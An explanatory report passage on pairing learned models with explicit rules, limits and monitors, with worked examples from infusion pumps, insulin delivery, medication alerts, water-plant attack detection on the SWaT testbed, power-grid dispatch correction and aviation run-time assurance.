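Guo and colleagues cite the 1.00 and the 0.63 in their survey, but that gap applies only to study inclusion. For recurrence, GPT-4 alone was already close to the physicians. Study inclusion probably benefited most because it depends on several criteria, which a rule combines exactly. If a patient must meet five criteria and a model judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. Rules remove errors in combining the facts, but the model may still misread the facts themselves.

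Even with no errors in 206 independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.5%. The adjudicator reviewed only disagreements, so if the physicians and the system made the same error, it would have counted as correct. All the reports concerned one disease and one kind of scan. Newer language models might also do better than GPT-4 without the rules, in which case the rules would add less.

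The system also intercepted both reports in which the researchers had deliberately left details that could identify the patient. This is a useful demonstration, but with only two tests, the system could still miss as many as 78% of such reports.

Adding rules doesn't always help much. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* compared GPT-4 with rules for extracting patients' age at diagnosis from 80 clinical notes. GPT-4 alone achieved an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the rules, and combining their answers didn't improve the results considerably. Here the rules extracted ages from the text, as GPT-4 did, whereas in the scan study they checked and combined facts that GPT-4 had already found.

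GPT-4 did sometimes invent an age at diagnosis, which may be worse in a medical record than leaving it blank. When a note didn't contain the age, GPT-4 still supplied one almost half the time, and the rules did so about a third of the time.

Rules for free text also take work to maintain. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* describes a program that checks X-ray reports for confusions between left and right. The program needs lists of body parts that belong together, such as the femur and tibia with the knee. Software drafted the lists, but a radiologist had to examine each false alarm and each missed error in the development data and correct the lists by hand.

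### Limits on infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. Modern "smart" pumps store dose limits for each drug. If a dose exceeds a soft limit, the pump displays a warning that the nurse can override. If it exceeds a hard limit, the pump won't start until the nurse changes the dose.

Suppose a drug has a soft limit of 20 units per kilogram per hour and a hard limit of 40, both invented for illustration. A doctor prescribes 12 for a patient who weighs 80 kg.

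| Mistake | Dose the pump checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse types 120 instead of 12 | 120 | Blocked |
| Nurse types 21 instead of 12 | 21 | Warning, which the nurse can override |
| Nurse types 18 instead of 12 | 18 | No warning |
| Nurse enters the weight in pounds, as 176 | 12 | No warning |

In the last case, the patient receives 2.2 times the intended dose, or about 26 units per kilogram of actual body weight. That is above the soft limit, but the pump doesn't detect it because it calculates the dose from the wrong weight. Entering the wrong drug name causes a similar problem, because the pump then applies another drug's limits. The hard limit works best against large typing errors, which are also the most likely to kill.

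The standard dose limit is wrong for some patients. A person who has taken strong opioids for cancer pain for months may need a dose that would stop another patient's breathing. A hard limit set for ordinary patients would leave that person in pain, but removing the limit would expose everyone else to tenfold errors. A hospital can create a separate profile with higher limits for palliative care, or require a second clinician to approve the dose. Both options rely on staff correctly establishing another fact, such as whether the patient is used to opioids.

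The drug library's limit can also be too high. A dose below it may harm a frail patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly, and the pump would give no warning. Only monitoring the patient would reveal the problem.

### Bounds on automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system sets a new dose every few minutes, unlike a pump with a fixed programme. A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose, a controller calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. Fixed bounds can limit the rate of delivery, and the system can stop delivery when glucose is low or falling fast.

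A limit on the dose still helps when the sensor is wrong. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 2 mmol/L, and the target is 6. The true level is 6, but the sensor reads 15. The controller calculates that the patient needs $(15-6)/2 = 4.5$ units, which would cause a dangerous drop in glucose. If a rule allows at most 1 extra unit over the next few hours, glucose falls to about 4, near the bottom of the normal range. Unlike the lender's 40% rule, this limit doesn't depend on the figure that may be wrong.

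The bound has to cover a running total, though. Insulin acts for hours, so twelve doses of 0.4 units in an hour add up to 4.8 units, even if a limit of 0.5 units on each dose would allow every one. A safer rule is

$$\text{insulin still active} + \text{next dose} \le \text{limit}$$

An insulin limit that suits a patient one day can be wrong on another. Steroid treatment or an infection can sharply raise the need for insulin, and a system held at its usual limit may leave glucose too high for hours. Stopping delivery protects against low glucose, but a person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin can become dangerously ill within a day. The system must therefore alert the patient or a carer while there is still time to act.

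### Ignored warnings and hard stops

Clinicians override many of the warnings from medication software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found override rates between 49% and 96%.

Overriding a medication alert can be the right decision. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 82,889 of them (53%). The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half to be appropriate. If the same share held for all overrides, clinicians accepted about 75,000 alerts, rightly dismissed about 44,000, and wrongly dismissed about 39,000. Many of the accepted alerts prevented no injury, because the orders would have done no harm.

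Only 12% of overrides were appropriate when the alert concerned a patient's kidney function, compared with 92% when it concerned an allergy, so the hospital should treat the two types of alert differently. Kidney alerts may need to be harder to override, while most of the overridden allergy alerts probably shouldn't have appeared, perhaps because the allergy list was out of date.

A stronger barrier does change behaviour, but it can harm patients. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) reports a randomised trial of an alert that blocked orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it cause bleeding. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had delays in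 treatment they needed.

The trial showed that the combination was sometimes the right treatment, so a rule that forbade it was wrong for some patients. The trial didn't measure how much bleeding the hard stops prevented, so it doesn't show that they do more harm than good. A hard stop is easier to justify for a dose that no patient could need, such as one a hundred times the normal amount.

### What the FDA expects

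The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows medical device manufacturers to get approval for some changes to an AI model before they make them. Its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

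The manufacturer of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it every year on each hospital's records. Its plan could set a rule with statistical conditions, allowing a new version only if it catches at least 60% of cases in recent data without raising more false alerts than the old one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release versions that follow it without a new application. Using the model to predict kidney failure as well would fall outside the plan because it would be a new purpose.

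A change plan doesn't cover a model that deteriorates without being changed, as all four of Kopanitsa's systems did. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, encourages manufacturers to monitor performance after release, and to describe their monitoring plan in the application if they rely on it to control risks. Such guidance isn't binding, and a draft only proposes what the agency may later recommend.

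In September 2025, the FDA was still seeking practical methods for detecting changes in the performance of AI-enabled medical devices, including changes caused by drift, through its request for public comment, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that only a small number of recent reports describe monitoring systems in operation, which suggests that few hospitals had much experience to offer.

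The FDA also addresses its documents mainly to manufacturers, while many causes of deterioration in a model's performance arise inside the hospital. If a laboratory starts returning blood counts two hours later than before, the hospital can see the delay in its own records, but the company that built the sepsis model may not know unless the hospital shares the data.

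## Critical infrastructure: water, power and transport

Many of the rules for a water plant or a power grid follow from physical laws that hold everywhere, whereas a hospital's dose limit is a judgement that suits most patients. Engineers can therefore write down many of these rules before anyone builds a model. Sensors report every few seconds, so a program can check the rules continuously without waiting for outcomes.

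Some of these rules are equipment limits, such as the highest current a power line can carry, which a bad decision can break. Others are conservation laws, which no decision can break, so if the readings seem to break one, either a reading is wrong or the rule leaves something out. Conservation laws therefore provide a way to check the facts that other rules depend on, whereas the lender has no such law to show that a payslip is forged.

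### A tank that has to balance

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 2 m². In one minute, 100 litres flow in and 70 litres flow out. The level should rise by

$$\frac{V_{\text{in}} - V_{\text{out}}}{A} = \frac{0.100 - 0.070}{2} = 0.015 \text{ m}$$

or 15 mm. Each level reading can be off by 2 mm, so the measured change can be off by 4 mm. Each flow meter can be off by 1 litre a minute, which adds another 1 mm for the two meters together. The program therefore accepts a rise of 10 to 20 mm. If the level sensor shows a rise of only 3 mm, one of the three instruments is faulty or water is leaving by a route without a meter. The check can't show which.

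The program needs a longer window to detect small leaks. A leak of 5 litres a minute lowers the level by only 2.5 mm in a minute, which sensor error can hide, but by 150 mm in an hour. In that hour the meters' errors can total 60 mm and the level sensor's error is still at most 4 mm, so the program can't mistake the leak for measurement error.

Engineers often estimate the tolerance from data. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) recorded how far the balance was off during normal operation and set the tolerance at 1.5 times the value that 99.9% of the errors stayed below. They also checked that a running pump passed roughly its usual flow and a stopped pump passed none. They skipped the moments when a pump was switching on or off, because this rule can fail briefly then. These rules are based on physics, with numbers estimated statistically.

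### The Secure Water Treatment testbed

Many researchers test such rules on Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It purifies five gallons of water a minute in six stages, according to *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017). Its best-known dataset, from 2015, covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers attacked the plant. The dataset contains second-by-second readings from 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). Most papers count 36 attacks, but *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) counts 41, and Nijsse and colleagues count 35 because they treat each unbroken run of attack readings as one attack.

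*A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) compared three detectors on this data. The first used 38 rules that engineers derived from the plant's design. The second was a neural network that predicted each sensor's next reading from the previous 60 seconds and raised an alarm if the prediction was far off.

The third detector combined learning with rules. A program sorted each sensor's changes into typical patterns, such as filling or draining, and searched five days of normal data for if-then rules that never failed. For example, a rule might be that if a tank is above a certain level, a certain valve is closed. Checking some rules still requires the learned patterns, because their conditions include whether a sensor's latest change fits a particular pattern.

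| Detector | Attack readings flagged | Normal readings flagged | Attacks detected, of 36 | Attacks detected, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 engineers' rules | 76% | 0.51% | 18 | 15 |
| Neural network, fewer alarms | 7% | 0.04% | 6 | 6 |
| Neural network, more alarms | 62% | 0.57% | 11 | 9 |
| 5,805 mined rules | 71% | 0.03% | 19 | 15 |
| 17,737 mined rules | 79% | 0.12% | 33 | 31 |

An attack counted as detected if the detector flagged a larger share of readings during the attack than during normal operation. The stricter test required five times the normal share. Even that test is easy to pass, since the largest set of rules could do so by flagging four seconds of a ten-minute attack.

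The mined rules did best partly because they fitted the plant's noise. In a second testbed, a rule written by engineers with a threshold of 60 caused 55 false alarms, while a mined version with a threshold of about 59.04 caused none. Around 65% of the mined rules for SWaT also linked stages that aren't next to each other, which the engineers' rules didn't.

The mined rules have two weaknesses. First, there are 17,737 of them, too many for anyone to read, although an alarm can still show which rule was broken. Second, a rule that held for five days may describe how the plant happened to run rather than how it has to run. If the plant never ran two pumps together in that time, the program may learn that they never run together and raise an alarm the first time an operator needs both.

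*Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) combined the approaches in the opposite order, deriving equations from the plant's design and then training simple classifiers on the equations' inputs and outputs. In tests on the plant, the classifiers detected both attacks and raised no false alarms, but two attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate.

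### Scores that flatter a detector

In Feng and colleagues' table, the engineers' rules flagged 76% of attack readings but detected only half of the attacks. One attack lasted about ten hours and accounts for roughly two-thirds of all attack readings, so a detector that catches it flags a high share of the readings even if it misses many of the other attacks.

A common scoring method called point adjustment makes this problem much worse. If a detector flags any reading during an attack, the method counts every reading in that attack as detected. A detector that flags one reading in a thousand at random would almost certainly flag at least one of the 36,000 readings in the ten-hour attack. Point adjustment would then count all 36,000 as detected, which is about 66% of all attack readings in the dataset. The detector's F1 score would be at least 0.79, compared with about 0.002 without the adjustment.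 *PhaseNet++* (2026) rejects point adjustment for this dataset and describes its own evaluation as conservative for that reason.

An F1 score also depends on the share of anomalies in the test data. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.983 for a small neural network that missed 108 of 13,495 anomalous sequences and flagged 342 of 16,496 normal ones, or about 2%. Anomalies made up 45% of its test set, compared with 12% of the readings in the standard four-day attack record. At 12%, the same error rates would give an F1 score of about 0.93. If one sequence in a thousand were anomalous, fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct, and the alarm would be on for about half an hour a day.

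### The newest results on SWaT

Nijsse and colleagues developed their rules to check data that several plants contribute to a shared attack detector, but also tested them on SWaT's recorded attacks. They counted an attack as covered if more than 1% of its readings broke a rule. Five rules covered 12 of the 35 attacks, and 0.21% of normal readings broke a rule. Nine rules covered 20 attacks, and 0.36% of normal readings broke a rule.

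They chose the larger set after the smaller one missed the ten-hour attack, so the second result partly reflects tuning to the test. Even with nine rules, 15 attacks broke no rule often enough to count as detected. An earlier audit they cite found that mined rules flagged 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. These figures are lower than the 33 that Feng and colleagues reported, but that study used thousands of rules and an easier definition of detection.

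Rule coverage depends on what the plant measures. In a water distribution testbed where nobody metered consumers' water use, Nijsse and colleagues found no reliable tank balances. Seven pump and valve rules covered 3 of 14 attacks. In a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, their program found only three weak rules.

Learned detectors have more trouble with drift. Some of SWaT's chemical sensor readings shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal days and the attack days because reagents ran low and probes got dirty. This shift and a numerical fault in the software kept a neural network's F1 score at 0.27. When Nijsse and colleagues removed these sensors and fixed the fault, the score rose to 0.76. A tank balance doesn't use the chemical readings, so this drift couldn't affect it.

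A rule checker can detect that a rule was broken, but not why. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes rule checkers at SWaT that raise an alarm when a valve opens too slowly. The checkers can't distinguish a worn valve from an attack, so the researchers don't count such alarms as false. That is reasonable for an operator who wants to know about both, but an automatic response designed for attackers, such as cutting off remote access, wouldn't fix a worn valve.

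### Correcting a power grid's dispatch

Grid operators regularly decide how much power each generator should produce, called the dispatch. They want the cheapest dispatch that meets demand without overloading anything. Conventional solvers can calculate it but are slow for large grids, so researchers train neural networks to predict the answer.

A program can check such a prediction with the same physics that the solver uses. At every point of the network,

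$$\text{generation} - \text{demand} - \text{power leaving on the lines} = 0$$

*Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2026) measures how far each prediction is from this balance. It also records a violation if a line carries more than 100.1% of its rated load, or if a generator's output is more than 0.1 megawatts (MW) outside its limits. It applies similar tests to voltages.

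If a prediction fails a condition, a program can project it, which means replacing it with the closest dispatch that meets every condition. Suppose demand is 100 MW, and a model proposes 75 MW from generator A, at $20 per megawatt-hour, and 25 MW from generator B, at $30. The only line from A can safely carry just 70 MW, so this dispatch would overload it. The closest dispatch that respects the limit and still meets demand is 70 MW from A and 30 MW from B. This raises the cost by about 2%, from $2,250 to $2,300 an hour.

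Real grids have thousands of limits that interact, so the correction takes several steps. *UNION* (2026) works as follows:

1. If a generator exceeds its limit for reactive power, the part of alternating current that supports voltage, fix its reactive power at the limit.
2. If the generator that makes up any remaining imbalance exceeds its own limit, spread the excess over others with spare capacity.
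3. Correct voltages by changing the settings of nearby generators.
4. Relieve overloaded lines by moving production to generators that load them less.

The program stops when the dispatch meets every limit, when it can't find an acceptable change, or when it runs out of attempts. In the last two cases, the operator needs another method to find a safe dispatch.

A low-cost dispatch can still be infeasible. If two generators charge the same price, moving production from one to the other leaves the total cost unchanged but may overload a line. On a network with 300 nodes, one method in *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) came within 0.003% of the best cost, yet its constraint violations were among the largest. *ML-OPF-Bench* also found that reducing one kind of violation can increase another, and that a method that restores feasibility took 10 to 100 times as long as one that doesn't.

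*A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) measured the trade-off between constraint violations and cost. Compared with an earlier learned method, its network reduced violations by a factor of 6.7, while the gap between its cost and the lowest possible cost grew by a factor of only 1.1. It also needed much less computing time. Although the framework is called hard-constrained, a faster variant still exceeded generators' reactive power limits on a European grid model with 9,241 nodes. The paper recommends this variant only if the operator can tolerate some violations of this kind.

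Correction can be fast in small networks. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) tested solar installations on networks with 33 and 129 nodes. The time a general-purpose solver took to project each prediction varied. The paper's method uses a direct formula instead, which was 28 times faster and gave a result 0.059% worse than the optimum.

These tests leave out some of the hardest cases. The grid foundation model benchmark compares costs only for scenarios that a conventional solver could solve. The hard-constrained study tested line failures only where a simplified version of the problem had a solution and the calculation was numerically stable. In a real emergency, there may be no dispatch that meets all demand within all limits, so projection cannot find one and somebody has to decide which customers lose power.

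### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers use the term run-time assurance for a design, based on the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a learned component to a simpler fallback. Suppose a neural network uses a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway. The monitor, a separate program, compares the position estimated from the camera with the position from satellite navigation. If the camera estimate is 5 metres left of the centreline and the satellite estimate is 30 metres left, the 25-metre difference exceeds a tolerance of, say, 15 metres. The monitor then switches control to a conventional autopilot, which climbs away for another attempt.

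Like the lender's second check, the monitor must use different evidence from that used by the system it checks. Even then, the aircraft abandons a good approach if the fault is in the satellite signal.

According to Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, documents from the European and US aviation regulators, EASA and the FAA, place learned components behind an independently designed monitor, limit them with hard constraints, and keep a human in a supervising role. Grosvenor and colleagues report the same of a standard that SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, are developing. They work for a company that builds a system of this kind, so their account isn't neutral. They claim in the abstract that guidance in aviation and other fields "now requires this pattern". In the paper, they describe the sources as a mixture of concept papers, roadmaps, a proposed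 rule, a policy memorandum, research and an unfinished standard, and acknowledge that these don't form one certification regime. These sources support a claim that there is broad agreement about the design, but not that it is legally required.

Grosvenor and colleagues also argue that a model's own confidence can't replace the monitor because the model may be confident and wrong, which is also why uncertainty triggers can fail.

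In September 2026, the FAA began using an AI system to help manage airspace, but Grosvenor and colleagues report that human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and signals. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and six other countries published voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" (meaning physical safety).

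The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for switching a plant back to its non-AI systems, and to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. They also want AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". They warn that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents, and advise operators to compare the number of false and true alarms.

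CISA and its partners suggest that operators can move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection as their processes mature. For a model that predicts when machines need maintenance, their example of monitoring is a control chart-style method that detects unusual predictions. They don't ask for formal proofs or any particular kind of rule, so their guidance doesn't support the view that high-stakes systems always need more explicit rules. An operator following the guidance would probably use both thresholds and anomaly detection, because a plant can only revert to its old controls at a threshold if somebody has defined one.

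### When stopping is dangerous

Blocking a loan delays the applicant by a day or two, but infrastructure operators often have much less time to resolve a blocked decision. If a town uses 200 m³ of water an hour and its reservoir holds 1,200 m³, the town has six hours of water after a check stops the treatment plant. A false alarm does little harm if an engineer clears it within an hour, but it could leave the town without water if it happens on a weekend when the plant is unstaffed.

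The false-alarm rates on SWaT would be too high for automatic shutdowns. The largest set of mined rules flagged 0.12% of normal readings, or about 104 seconds a day. If these false alarms came in ten-second bursts and each burst stopped the plant, the plant would stop about ten times a day. Such rules are better for alerting an operator, and automatic shutdowns are better reserved for limits that normal operation never approaches.

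Even an equipment limit can be wrong to enforce. A rule that stops a pump when it overheats protects the pump, but if the pump is supplying water to firefighters, the town may prefer to keep it running even if that ruins it.

When a check rejects a power grid's dispatch, the operator has very little time to replace it. If demand has risen from 100 to 110 MW, keeping the previous dispatch leaves the grid 10 MW short. The operator could fall back on a slower conventional solver, but has to start it before the old dispatch becomes unsafe. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and climbing away from a runway is a safe fallback only while there is enough fuel for another approach. A monitor that rejects three good approaches may therefore cause an emergency by leaving the aircraft short of fuel.

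### When a faulty sensor satisfies every rule

The tank balance tests only changes in level. If the sensor always reads 400 mm too high and the true level rises from 100 to 115 mm, the reading rises from 500 to 515 mm and the balance still holds exactly. A controller that refills the tank when the reading falls to 300 mm will never do so, because the sensor still reads 400 mm when the tank is empty. The rule that a running pump must produce a flow would raise an alarm only once there was no water left to pump.

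Fitting rules to data can hide such faults too. Nijsse and colleagues' balances include a constant that accounts for unmetered losses and sensor bias. If a meter was already wrong during the normal days used for fitting, the program treats its error as part of the plant's normal behaviour. A detector trained on the same days would also classify the error as normal, so adding statistical monitoring wouldn't help.

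Genuine readings from an earlier time also obey the laws of physics because the plant produced them. When Nijsse and colleagues cut genuine recordings into pieces and rearranged them, only 0.12% to 0.36% of the readings broke a rule, mostly where two pieces met. This was below their 1% threshold, so the data passed. They conclude that detecting such data requires proof of where it came from, such as a cryptographic record, because physical rules can't establish when a sensor took a reading.

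An inexpensive float switch near the bottom of the tank would expose the faulty sensor. The switch closes when the water falls below 200 mm, independently of the level sensor, so a closed switch contradicts a sensor reading of 600 mm. The switch can also stick, and the operator will find out only by testing it.
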